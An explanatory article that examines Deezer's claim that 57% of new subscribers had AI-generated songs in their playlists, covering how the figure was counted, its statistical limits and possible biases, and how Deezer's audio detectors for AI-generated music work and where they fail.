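# Deezer's finding that 57% of new subscribers had AI-generated songs in their playlists

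## What Deezer and Tidal announced

In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer, a French music streaming service, from other streaming services. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, meaning a recording that a generative AI tool made from start to finish. On 17 November 2026, Deezer said that 57% of people have such music in their playlists, wrongly applying the figure to people in general. Terroy (2026), in *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, reported for Reuters that the figure covers only people who had just joined from another service.

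The loose wording comes from Deezer. In the summary at the top of the press release *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, the company's press contact, Wendel (2026), wrote that 74% of streaming users do not think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do". The words about new subscribers come at the end of the same sentence, so anyone quoting it in a hurry is likely to leave them out.

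The 74% comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for Deezer among 9,000 people in eight countries, 6,672 of whom used music streaming. The 57% comes from Deezer's own account data. Because the two figures cover different groups of people, the release does not compare any listener's belief with that listener's own playlists. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, nevertheless presented them as "a significant gap" between what listeners think they have and what they actually have. The gap may well be real, but its size cannot be calculated from these two figures.

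Deezer began in Paris in 2007 and employs around 530 people. It operates in about 180 countries, and its shares trade on Euronext Paris. It sells subscriptions directly through its app and website, and indirectly through partners such as telephone companies, retailers and makers of audio hardware, according to its annual filing (Deezer, 2025). It had 8.9 million subscribers in mid-2026, 5.8 million of them direct, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s direct subscribers grow to 5.8m in H1 2026* (2026). The October arrivals equal about 0.6% of its subscriber base.

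On 24 November 2026, Tidal, a streaming service owned by the financial technology company Block, announced that from 9 December it will delete fully AI-generated tracks and refuse new ones (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). Tidal made this decision separately from Deezer and justified it with figures from its own catalogue.

### How a generated song reaches a playlist

Music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a text request into a finished song. To put the song on Deezer or Tidal, its maker normally uses a distributor, a company that delivers recordings from artists and labels to streaming services. Musicians without a record label also use distributors, so AI-generated songs can arrive in the same delivery as songs recorded by musicians.

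The streaming service then adds the track to its catalogue. A listener may find it through search, a recommendation or someone else's playlist, and may save it. A listener's library consists of all the tracks, albums and playlists they have saved on a service.

Someone who changes services usually wants to keep this collection. A library import copies it by matching each saved track to the same track in the new service's catalogue. In a June 2026 release, Deezer (2026) directed newcomers to a transfer tool called Tune My Music. The user logs in to Deezer or opens an account, selects the old service, and transfers playlists, albums, artists and songs. These imports show Deezer what people collected while they were customers of its competitors. Deezer keeps the fully AI-generated tracks it detects out of its own recommendations and editorial playlists, but listeners built these collections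 under other services' rules and recommendations, which Deezer does not control.

A distributor can declare that a song is AI-generated when delivering it, or the streaming service can examine the audio. Distributors often depend on uploaders to disclose AI use, and an uploader who wants to pass a generated song off as a human band's work has a reason not to. Tidal uses both methods. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* quoted Tidal's June 2026 demand that distributors identify AI-generated content before it reaches the platform. According to Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026), the November ban covers both tracks that distributors label and tracks that Tidal's own tools identify.

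### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks

Deezer's "100% AI-generated" and Tidal's "wholly AI-generated" both refer to a fully AI-generated track, meaning a recording made entirely by a generative AI tool. An AI-assisted track is a recording by a person who used AI for part of the work, such as mixing the sound or separating the instruments in an old tape. Deezer did not count AI-assisted tracks in its 57% figure, and Tidal will continue to accept them.

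Deezer and Tidal limit their measures to fully AI-generated recordings largely for technical reasons. Tidal's *AI Policy*, in the version from before the ban, cited the limits of detection technology and the wish to avoid wrongly flagging human work. Tidal conceded that a track that is 99% AI-generated might go unlabelled, and said it would extend its measures to "substantially" AI-generated recordings once detection became more reliable. Lanternier gave Terroy a similar reason for Deezer's position, saying that tracks made with some AI assistance remain harder to detect.

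Tidal also distinguishes the recording from the composition, meaning the tune and words. It said it would take no action over AI-generated compositions. If a singer records a song written by a chatbot, Tidal treats the result as a human recording.

Other bodies define AI-generated music differently. ARIA, the Australian Recording Industry Association, counts a recording as AI-generated if generative AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements, such as the lead vocal. A track counts as AI-assisted only if humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. ARIA would therefore class a rock song with a real guitarist, a real drummer and a synthetic singer as AI-generated. Under Tidal's definition, the same song is not wholly AI-generated and stays on the service. ARIA's definition also includes tracks that Deezer's leaves out, so applying it to the same playlists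 could produce a figure higher than 57%.

### Detectors and the royalty pool

Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks from their audio since the beginning of 2025. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, described two patent applications for this detector, each for a method of finding signatures that distinguish synthetic audio from authentic recordings. The detector recognises the output of the most widely used music generators, including Suno and Udio, and Deezer can extend it to another generator once it has examples of that generator's songs.

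Any detector can miss a generated track or wrongly flag a human-made one. Its false positive rate is the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags. How much an error matters depends on what a company does with the result. Deezer labels a wrongly flagged song as AI-generated and removes it from recommendations. At Tidal, from 9 December, a wrong flag can lead to the song's removal from the catalogue.

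Much of the concern about what gets into that catalogue is about money. A streaming service divides a royalty pool among rights holders for each period, largely by share of streams. In the simplest version, a rights holder with *s* of the *S* total streams receives *s*/*S* of the pool. Suppose the pool holds €1 million and listeners play 100 million tracks, so each play earns one cent. If generated songs then add 2 million plays while the pool stays the same, each play earns about 0.98 cents, and roughly €19,600 goes to the people who uploaded the generated songs instead of to other rights holders. Deezer has changed this scheme with a payment model that it says rewards artists better, but any share paid to one rights holder still reduces what the others receive.

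Uploaders can collect royalties without an audience by using bots or other manipulation to produce plays, known as fraudulent streams. Music generators supply songs for this cheaply. Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) described a type of fraud in which people upload AI-generated songs by the thousand.

Deezer and Tidal disagree about how to treat genuine plays of AI-generated songs. Deezer excludes streams from its royalty calculations when it finds manipulation, but it pays for the rest because, in Lanternier's view, a song has value to a subscriber who wants to hear it. Tidal decided in June to keep fully AI-generated tracks available but pay no royalties on them. In November, it announced that it would remove them instead.

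### Deezer's interest in the subject

Deezer competes for customers on its openness about AI music. In its results for 2025, it attributed the momentum in its user growth to "clearer brand positioning centered on artists, AI transparency and authentic fan connections". Its direct subscribers rose by 8.7% over the year to mid-2026, but losses among subscribers who come through partners pulled the total down by 3.5%, according to Music Business Worldwide. Deezer therefore needs people to subscribe directly, and many of the most likely candidates already use another service. The 57% figure comes from people who switched from other services, and it suggests to those who have not that their current service has let AI music into their playlists without their noticing.

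In the June release, Deezer linked the statistic to its sales pitch quite openly. It reported an earlier version of the figure, 43% of people switching to Deezer, and launched a free online tool that scans playlists on 20 streaming platforms for AI-generated tracks. Instructions for moving to Deezer appeared further down the page. The November figure also came alongside a product. Deezer had announced in October that it would let users exclude fully AI-generated music from their search results, and on the day of the survey release Reuters reported that this filter would appear in December.

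Deezer sells its AI-music detector, so new figures on the spread of AI music also serve as an argument for buying it. In January 2026 Deezer (2026) announced that it was licensing the technology, after what it called successful tests with Sacem, the French agency that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. Sacem became a customer, and by July so had EJI, which protects performers' rights in Hungary, and BumaStemra, a Dutch society with 38,000 members. Deezer (2026) listed the two newer customers in its half-year results under the heading "Monetization of AI detection tool". It also offers the detector to distributors and other streaming services.

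Deezer published its count of daily AI-generated uploads at least seven times between November 2025, when it released the first edition of the Ipsos survey (Deezer, 2025), and November 2026. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) credited the company with having "driven the conversation" by regularly publishing facts and figures.

None of this makes the 57% false. Rights agencies that pay for a detector have reason to care whether it works, and Deezer regularly publishes a figure that makes its case less dramatic, which is that fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on its service. Deezer's commercial interest shows more in how it words its claims than in how it counts. In the notes to its October release, for example, Wendel called Deezer the first "and so far only" streaming platform to tag AI-generated music explicitly,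 although Tidal had introduced its own AI badge in July.

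## How the 57% was counted

Deezer first had to identify which new subscribers had come from another streaming service. More than 53,000 did so in October, and about 30,000 of them, or nearly 57%, had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

Deezer can tell that a new subscriber used Spotify if they import their library, because they have to choose which service to copy from. It can't tell this from a new account alone. The 53,000 are therefore most probably the people who imported music in October, who may be only part of that month's new subscribers. Deezer's growth fits this reading. Its direct subscribers are increasing by nearly 9% a year, a net gain of roughly 40,000 a month, and new subscribers must also replace those who cancel. If just 1% of direct subscribers cancelled each month, Deezer would need nearly 100,000 new ones a month to grow at that pace.

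### From import to label

A library import transfers information about tracks, not the audio itself. The transfer tool reads each track's title, artist and album from the old service, and often its ISRC, a standard code that identifies a recording. It uses these details to find Deezer's copy and adds that to a new playlist under the old name. Tracks that Deezer does not carry are left out. Imports are free and have no size limit, according to Deezer's *How much AI music is there in your playlists?* (2026), so a user can import many thousands of songs at once.

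Deezer runs its detector on the recordings in its own catalogue, so when someone imports a song, it can look up whether the matched copy already has an AI label instead of analysing the song again. Wendel reported that by mid-October the company had detected more than 42 million fully AI-generated tracks and tagged over 14 million albums. Under this method, an imported song counts as AI-generated if it matches one of those tracks, regardless of how the old service labelled it.

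The November release is inconsistent about where Deezer looked. Wendel wrote that most of the new subscribers had fully AI-generated music "in their library", and in the next sentence that nearly 57% had at least one such track "in their playlists". For Reuters, Terroy used "library". The two words can mean different things, since a listener may save an album or like a song without adding it to a playlist.

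Playlists are part of the library, so at least as many people have an AI-generated track in their library as have one in a playlist. If Deezer searched only playlists, 57% is a minimum for whole libraries. If it searched whole libraries, the share for playlists is 57% or lower, and the claim about playlists is somewhat too strong. The two shares may be close, because several services treat a user's liked songs as one long playlist.

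### What "at least one" implies

The one-track threshold greatly affects the result. A person with one AI-generated song among 5,000 counts as much as someone who saves only AI-generated songs. People with large libraries are also more likely to meet the threshold than people with the same taste and smaller libraries.

A short calculation gives the share of AI-generated tracks needed to reach 57%. Let *p* be the share of saved tracks that are fully AI-generated, and *n* the number of tracks in a library. A track picked at random is not AI-generated with probability 1 − *p*. If the tracks in a library are independent of one another, the probability that none of the *n* tracks is AI-generated is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that the library contains at least one is therefore

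1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 0.57 gives *p* = 1 − 0.43^(1/*n*). The middle column below shows *p* for libraries of different sizes. The last column shows how many libraries of each size would contain at least one AI-generated track if *p* were 0.17%.

| Tracks in the library | Share *p* needed to reach 57% | Libraries with at least one if *p* is 0.17% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84% | 16% |
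| 500 | 0.17% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.04% | 97% |

If a typical new subscriber has 500 saved tracks, about one in 600 tracks across all new subscribers' libraries would have to be AI-generated to produce the 57% figure. For every library size in the table, the average library needs only about 0.84 AI-generated tracks to produce it. Under the same assumption, 43% of people would have none, 36% exactly one, 15% two and about 5% three or more. Most of the people Deezer counted as having AI-generated songs would have just one.

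The threshold also magnifies detector errors. Deezer puts its detector's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. At that limit, up to 9.5% of libraries with 1,000 human-made tracks would be counted by mistake.

The independence assumption does not hold for real libraries. Someone who plays background music to fall asleep, or who likes a particular AI-generated act, may save dozens of AI-generated tracks, while someone who listens only to 1970s rock may have none. Because of this clustering, the 57% is compatible with a much higher overall share of AI-generated tracks. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 libraries of 500 tracks each, 430 contain no AI-generated music, 520 contain one AI-generated track and 50 contain 100. The share of libraries with at least one is still 57%, but AI-generated tracks make up 1.1% of all saved music instead of 0.17%.

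If 0.17% of saved tracks are AI-generated and people always save those tracks ten at a time, only about 8% of 500-track libraries would contain any.

Differences in library size have a smaller effect. If half the libraries hold 100 tracks and half hold 900, the average is still 500, but *p* has to be about 0.26% to produce 57%.

Each person counted in the 57% has at least one AI-generated track, so the average library must contain at least 0.57 such tracks, or 0.11% of a 500-track library. The figure sets no useful maximum, because the people counted could have any number of these tracks. Readers could tell how much AI-generated music newcomers have if Deezer published the number of such tracks per library, or at least their total as a share of all imported tracks.

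### The playlist checker

Deezer offers individuals a figure of this second kind through the free online playlist checker it launched on 11 June 2026. The user picks a service, connects an account and, after the scan, receives what RouteNote's *Deezer launches AI tool to detect AI-generated music in playlists* called an AI score for the library. The checker scans up to 100 playlists, is available in 27 languages and works with services including Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music and Amazon Music.

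CNEWS's *Intelligence artificielle : Deezer lance un détecteur de musique créée par IA* (2026) notes that the site gives the score as a percentage of all the music scanned and does not name the tracks behind it. Gizmodo's *This free tool can help spot AI slop* says, however, that users can see which tracks might be AI-generated. A hands-on test in TechRadar's *Deezer just launched a free site to scan your playlists* supports CNEWS. The writer connected a Spotify account and scored 0%, while some colleagues scored 1% and were not told which song was responsible.

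These few scores can't confirm or refute the 57%. The people who took the test work for a technology publication, and the writer was an outspoken opponent of AI-generated music who listened mostly to songs from the 2000s. Rounding may also affect the scores. One AI-generated track in a 500-track library is 0.2%, so if the site rounds to the nearest whole number, it would show 0%, and a score of 1% would take at least three tracks. In the simple model above, with 500 tracks in every library, 57% of users would have at least one AI-generated track, but only about 5% would see a score above zero. A person can therefore score 0% and still belong to the group that Deezer counts.

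It is also uncertain which playlists the checker covers. TechRadar thought it most likely scans only playlists users made themselves, not those a service generates automatically and perhaps not those saved from other people. If the October count included saved playlists and the checker does not, the two could give different results for the same account.

### Who the count includes and misses

Random error in the 57% is very small. If the October arrivals were a random sample of the people who might move to Deezer, the standard error would be the square root of 0.57 × 0.43 / 53,000, or about 0.22 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.4 points either way.

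That margin does not account for differences between people who move to Deezer and people who stay with their current service. Suppose half of all streaming users resemble the October arrivals, and only 30% of the other half have an AI-generated track. The figure for everyone would then be 43.5%, which is 13.5 points lower, a difference more than thirty times the margin of error. The 30% is invented, but Deezer's count does not rule it out.

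Country is one likely difference. Deezer (2026) reports that France accounted for 3.8 million of its 5.7 million direct subscribers in the first quarter of 2026, and for most of the growth over the previous year. If October followed the same pattern, the count mainly describes people in France. French listeners may save more or less AI-generated music than listeners elsewhere, so the direction of this effect is unknown. The services people left may also affect the count, again in an unknown direction. Customers from a service that recommends AI-generated songs freely would arrive with more of them, but Deezer has given only a combined figure for all its competitors.

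Deezer's reputation could also raise or lower the figure. The company appeals to people who dislike AI-generated music, and those who have carefully avoided it would lower the share. Others may switch to Deezer because they have found such songs in their playlists, which would raise it.

The checker may have strengthened the second effect. Someone who scores 1% and wants to find the song has a reason to move their collection to Deezer, which labels AI-generated music, while someone who scores 0% has no new reason to leave their current service. TechRadar suggested that moving might be the only way to identify the track. Everyone who switches for this reason and brings the track along adds to the 57%. We don't know how many people did so, and anyone who deleted the suspicious songs from their account first would not be counted.

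People who import their playlists probably have larger collections than those who don't, since someone with 2,000 saved songs has more reason to transfer them than someone who mostly plays the radio. If the 53,000 are all importers, this raises the figure compared with streaming users in general. In the table above, going from 500 tracks to 1,000 with the same share of AI-generated tracks raises the chance of having at least one from 57% to 82%. If Deezer also counted people who imported nothing, they would lower the figure, since an empty library has no AI-generated tracks.

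Playlists made by other people probably raise the figure as well. A listener can save a 200-track playlist for studying without looking at the songs. If 1% of the tracks on such playlists are AI-generated, 87% of the playlists contain at least one. Deezer would count that listener as having AI-generated music in their playlists, even though they may never have chosen or heard it. People who do not switch services also commonly save playlists, so this affects what the figure means more than how well it applies to others.

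Failed matches can lower the count. An AI-generated song cannot be matched if it was never on Deezer or if Deezer has removed it. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that in July 2026 Deezer announced it would delete AI-generated tracks that were linked to fraud or had not been played for several months. A song that people play on Spotify but nobody plays on Deezer could therefore be deleted. A new subscriber with that song in their Spotify playlist would then lose it in the transfer, and if it was their only AI-generated track, Deezer would count them among the 43% who have none.

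A transfer tool can also pick the wrong recording. It might replace an AI-generated cover with the human original, or the original with the cover. The first mistake lowers the count and the second raises it, and there is no evidence on which is more common.

Several of the effects that push the figure up could be large, especially library size, but outsiders cannot calculate their total. The figure seems more likely to be too high than too low for the average streaming user. Another reason to expect a lower share among people who have used Deezer for years is that Deezer keeps the AI-generated tracks it detects out of its recommendations.

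### The rise from 43%

The increase from the 43% that Deezer reported in June is far too large to be random error in a count of this size. In the simple model, it means the number of AI-generated tracks per library rose by about half, from 0.56 to 0.84.

People may well have saved more AI-generated music as more of it appeared. Deezer's list of known AI-generated tracks also grew, from 13.4 million detected in 2025 to more than 42 million by mid-October 2026. Many of the additions were new songs, but any older songs that Deezer identified late would raise the count even if people saved the same music as before. The launch of the checker may also have changed who switches. Deezer could separate these causes by checking the libraries behind the 43% against its current list. If the share stayed near 43%, late identification would not explain the rise to 57%.

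### How news reports worded the figure

Most coverage of the June figure said that it applied only to people joining Deezer from other platforms. CNEWS quoted Deezer's sentence about them, and The Next Web's *Deezer’s new free tool scans your Spotify and Apple Music playlists* applied the number to people who switch from a rival. RouteNote and Gizmodo quoted the chief executive, Lanternier, who rounded it up to "nearly half of the users joining Deezer from another platform".

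Coverage in November was less consistent. Terroy stated the limit in a separate sentence. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Deezer-Studie*, covered the same release for the German trade magazine MusikWoche but left out the 57% and focused on what the 1,000 German respondents told Ipsos.

A week later, TechRadar ran *‘Bye AI music’: Tidal announces full ban on AI-generated songs* (Rogerson, 2026), whose headline also credited Deezer with revealing that "57% of people have AI tunes lurking in their playlists". The headline did not say that the figure covered only people joining Deezer from other services. Anyone who saw only the headline would take it as a finding about music listeners in general. Its wording closely follows Deezer's own summary, but in June Deezer had made the people joining from other services the subject of the sentence, so a reporter could not quote the number without mentioning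 them.

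## How a detector decides that a track is AI-generated

The detector behind the 57% figure searches the audio for traces that music generators leave when they convert a compressed description of a song into sound. People generally can't hear these traces, which don't depend on how good the tune is or whether the lyrics make sense.

Deezer keeps its working detector private, but its researchers have published two papers on the methods behind it. Other researchers have since tested those methods.

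### From sound to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the height of the sound wave at one instant. A CD-quality recording has 44,100 samples per second. They show how loud the music is at each moment, but not which pitches it contains. To find the pitches, software applies a Fourier transform, which splits the signal into steady waves and gives the strength of each. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats per second, measured in hertz. A low bass note may have a frequency of 60 hertz, while a cymbal produces sound above 10,000 hertz.

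The frequencies in a song change over time, so the software cuts the recording into short pieces and transforms each one separately. The results are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, a picture in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top and brightness shows strength. Image-recognition software can then search the spectrogram for patterns in the sound.

### Why generators leave regular peaks

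Most song generators like Suno and Udio work in two stages. One part of the model generates the song as a compressed code, which has far fewer values per second than audio. A decoder then expands the code into audio samples. The decoder often comes from a neural codec, a program that compresses and restores recordings.

The decoder adds values in upsampling layers. A layer with a stride of 4 turns each value into four. In the most common design, this is equivalent to inserting three zeros after every value and running a short filter to fill the gaps. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the zeros produce regular peaks in the spectrum.

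For example, if a layer receives a constant signal, such as 1, 1, 1, 1, the signal's spectrum has a single peak at zero hertz. After the layer inserts zeros, the signal becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. It now pulses regularly, so its spectrum also has peaks at the pulse rate and at multiples of that rate.

The same happens with any signal. Let the layer receive *f*ₛ values per second, written *s*[0], *s*[1], *s*[2] and so on. The strength of the signal at a frequency *f* is the size of the sum

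*S*(*f*) = Σ *s*[*n*] · e^(−2πi·*f*·*n*/*f*ₛ)

Raising *f* by *f*ₛ multiplies each term by e^(−2πi·*n*), which equals 1 for every whole number *n*, so the spectrum repeats every *f*ₛ hertz. These repeats are normally out of range, because a signal with *f*ₛ values per second can only represent frequencies up to *f*ₛ/2. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum, so they leave the spectrum unchanged. But with a stride of *k*, the signal has *k* times as many values per second and can represent frequencies up to *k*·*f*ₛ/2. The repeats within this wider range become part of the sound.

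Signals inside a neural network usually have an average far from zero, which gives them a strong peak at zero hertz. The layer copies that peak to *f*ₛ, 2*f*ₛ and so on. A stride of *k* produces ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, including the original (the brackets mean rounding down), so a stride of 8 produces five.

Each further layer copies the peaks from the layers before it. Encodec, a widely used neural codec, has four upsampling layers with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Together they multiply the number of values by 320 and produce 161 peaks. In audio with 48,000 samples per second, the peaks are 150 hertz apart. The filter in each layer could in principle remove the peaks, but it typically contains only three to seven values, too few to cancel them all.

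The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, not on the training music. Afchar and colleagues checked this by training a codec called DAC four times, twice on one music collection with different random starting values and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, though their heights differed slightly. A company can therefore retrain its generator on new songs without moving the peaks, but changing the strides moves them.

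*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* won the best paper award at ISMIR 2025, a conference on music and computing. In the conference's published reviews, three reviewers nominated it for the award, while a fourth thought it should be rejected for its poor presentation. The reviewers pointed out that researchers already knew the effect from image generation, so the new part was using it to detect AI-generated music. One asked why the method also works on generators whose output shows no clear peaks. Afchar and colleagues left those cases for future work, so their theory explains only part of the detector's success.

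### How a classifier learns the traces

Deezer's researchers had a detector before they had this explanation. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes how they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into classes. Such a program can easily learn the wrong thing. If most of the human-made examples are classical and most of the generated ones are pop, it may learn only to recognise classical music.

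To avoid this, the researchers took 25,000 human-made tracks from the Free Music Archive, an online collection, and passed each one through four decoders, in nine versions altogether. Each of the nine resulting copies had the same music and file quality as the original, plus the decoder's traces. Including the originals, the full set had 250,000 tracks. They trained the classifier on 70% of the songs, used 10% to monitor the training and kept 20% for the final test.

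The classifier was a fairly small neural network that examined 0.8 seconds of audio at a time. It was right 95.2% of the time when it used raw audio samples and 99.8% when it used the frequency strengths in a spectrogram. The spectrogram version correctly identified 99.7% of the human-made tracks.

Because all the generated examples were copies of human performances, the researchers also tried 50 songs that the generator MusicGen had made from text prompts. The classifier recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets. MusicGen uses Encodec, which was among the decoders in the training set. The test shows that a decoder's traces are enough to identify generated songs, but not that the classifier can recognise songs from an unfamiliar generator.

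The Fourier paper replaced the neural network with a much simpler method. The software first averages the spectrum over the whole recording. Notes come and go, so averaging smooths them out, while the comb of peaks stays in place. It then subtracts the lowest values around each frequency, which leaves only what rises above them. Finally, it keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, which contains little melody and mostly survives MP3 compression.

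The resulting list of heights, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, goes into a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each height by a weight and adds the results:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the weights rise at frequencies where generated tracks have peaks and fall where they don't. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold above which a track counts as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human-made tracks but misses more generated ones.

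This method correctly identified 99.87% of the human-made tracks from the Free Music Archive and at least 99.68% of the copies from each decoder. In another test with songs from Suno and Udio, it identified 99.97% of the human-made tracks and every song from the two generator versions it had trained on, Suno 3.5 and Udio 130. The method has about 10,000 adjustable values, compared with 20 million in SpecTTTra, a detector from another research group.

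A small model is cheap to run on a large catalogue, and a person can inspect which peaks led to a decision, which would help a musician dispute a wrong flag. At the University of Chicago, researchers drew on Deezer's work for Quicksilver, a browser extension that analyses a song as it plays without sending the audio to a server, according to UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?*

### Generators outside the training data

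The simple method caught only 39.83% of the songs from Udio 32, a version of Udio missing from its training data. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its model's design between versions, which would have moved the peaks. SpecTTTra, which had not trained on Udio 32 either, caught 96% of the songs, so they probably contain other traces that the simple method does not use.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, found the same weakness on a larger scale. It includes 361,166 tracks, some of them songs from ten generators, and compares 11 detectors. One was Deezer's published method, retrained on the study's own data. On ten-second excerpts, the retrained detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of human-made tracks and missed 2.8% of generated ones. On 30-second excerpts, these rates fell to 0.66% and 1.22%. This improvement fits the theory, because averaging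 over a longer excerpt smooths out the notes more.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the training ten times, leaving out a different generator each time, and tested the detectors on the one left out. The table gives the share of generated tracks that Deezer's published method missed for six of the ten generators.

| Generator | Missed when included in training | Missed when left out |
|---|---|---|
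| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

Detectors transfer well between some generators. For Deezer's method, a shared decoder seems to explain this better than shared training music, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues suggest. MAGNeT and MusicGen both use Encodec, and the experiment with DAC showed that the training music does not affect where the peaks lie. A detector trained to recognise MusicGen's peaks should therefore recognise MAGNeT's too.

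The missing generators hardly affected some larger neural networks. One of them, ResNet18, applies an image-recognition design to spectrograms and never missed more than 0.9% of the tracks. But it did badly when Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on human-made music from an unfamiliar source, 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, years before the generators in the benchmark existed. ResNet18 labelled about 72% of them as AI-generated. It had probably learned some feature of the human-made recordings in its training data, the problem Deezer's researchers had tried to avoid with their decoded copies. Deezer's published method wrongly flagged 5.6% of the older tracks, the lowest share among the nine detectors tested.

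Detectors can also do worse on new versions of a generator they were trained on. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of SpecTTTra on songs from Suno 5, which came out after SpecTTTra was trained. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.965 for Suno 3.5 but 0.360 for Suno 5. Deezer's simple method, trained on songs from the new version, scored 0.998. The paper, two of whose six authors are Deezer researchers, concludes that detectors still need retraining to cover new generators.

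In August 2025, WGBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* reported that Deezer had acknowledged its tool could only detect songs from certain generators. In October 2026, Wendel added Riffusion to the named generators and wrote that Deezer had made "significant progress" in detecting a generator's music without examples from it, but he gave no figures. The 57% is therefore based on songs from the best-known generators and an unknown share of the songs from others.

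### Altered audio

Before a generated song reaches a streaming service, the uploader may convert it to another file format, edit it in a music program or try to disguise where it came from. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar and colleagues tested eight common kinds of processing that were not included in the classifier's training. The classifier still caught most generated tracks after some kinds of processing, but after others it missed nearly all the copies from certain decoders.

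The classifier still identified at least 99.3% of human-made tracks correctly under each of the eight alterations. Afchar and colleagues concluded that it labels a track human-made by default when it finds no trace it recognizes. If Deezer's working detector behaves the same way, altered audio would mostly make it miss AI-generated tracks and rarely cause false positives, so the 57% figure would be too low.

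Commercial detectors have the same weakness. The 2025 journal article *The AI music arms race* found that one simple change to the audio easily fooled a commercial system. Liu and colleagues also found that detectors varied widely in how well they worked on processed audio, and that a detector could withstand one change but fail on another.

Training on altered examples restores much of the lost accuracy, but uploaders can always try new alterations. Afchar and colleagues compare the work to regularly updating antivirus software. Dugelay and colleagues instead built a detector that can recognise the comb of peaks after it has moved. On altered Suno 5 songs, it scored an F1 of 0.986, against 0.675 for the earlier Deezer method trained on the same altered material. They designed the detector for one type of alteration, and it gave only limited protection against a related one.

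A detector can also analyze a song's lyrics. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (Frohmann, Epure and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector working from a transcript of the singing handles altered audio and different generators better than the leading audio-based methods. This method does not work on instrumental music, such as the background tracks on many study and sleep playlists.

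### Why AI-assisted tracks are harder

Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that AI-assisted tracks remain harder to detect. This may be because the published methods look for traces of the decoder that produced the sound, which don't show how much of the creative work a person did.

In Deezer's first experiment, all of the "generated" training examples were human performances that had passed through a decoder. Repairing an old recording with an AI tool could leave similar traces if the tool rebuilds the sound with such a decoder. A band's recording of a song written by a chatbot has no such traces, because no decoder produced the sound.

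Recordings that mix human and AI-generated parts are also difficult to classify. If a producer puts a generated drum part under a human singer and guitarist, the voice and guitar can partly hide the generator's peaks. If only 20 seconds of a song are generated, averaging over the full length makes the peaks fainter. The detector's score may then fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and Afchar and colleagues warn against reading it as a "percentage of AI content".

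Liu and colleagues tested this middle ground with 9,887 tracks. They asked 31 professional musicians how to improve a set of human recordings, turned the suggestions into text instructions, and had a version of MusicGen remix those recordings and similar ones. Deezer's published method classified 36.8% of the remixes as human-made and the rest as AI-generated. The error rate for such tracks depends partly on the definition of AI-generated music. The benchmark counts the 36.8% as misses, but a service that wants to label only fully AI-generated music might count some of the other 63.2% as false positives, since people wrote and first performed the music.

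A detector that could measure how much of a recording is AI-generated would not have to label the whole track as either AI or human. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) works towards this by estimating the proportion of AI-generated stems (separate parts such as the vocals or drums) in a mix. Dugelay and colleagues caution that two-way classification may unfairly penalise legitimate hybrid works, and they want services to explain which kinds of AI use they flag.

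The 57% is meant to exclude AI-assisted tracks, but the detector may still classify some of them as AI-generated. A new subscriber whose only flagged song has a human singer over a generated backing would count towards the 57%, although the song does not fit Deezer's definition of AI-generated.

### Deezer's published error rates

The false positive rate used in the previous section comes from *Detect AI music*, a Deezer web page for potential business customers, where the company says the rate is "below 0.01%". When Deezer launched its playlist checker in June 2026, it said the detector was 99.8% accurate, explaining that it may miss about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks. Neither statement describes the test behind its figure.

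The research papers report false positive rates at least three times Deezer's stated maximum of 0.01%. Deezer's neural network wrongly flagged 0.3% of human-made tracks. Deezer's simple method flagged 0.13% in one test and 0.03% in the other. In the independent benchmark, the same method flagged between 0.66% and 5.6%, depending on the length of the excerpts and the source of the music.

These results do not disprove Deezer's claim. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues explain in the notes to the published code for *AI-Music Detection* that the method is one component of the working detector, which has several further layers and can produce significantly different results. Deezer can also analyse whole tracks instead of excerpts and set a high threshold.

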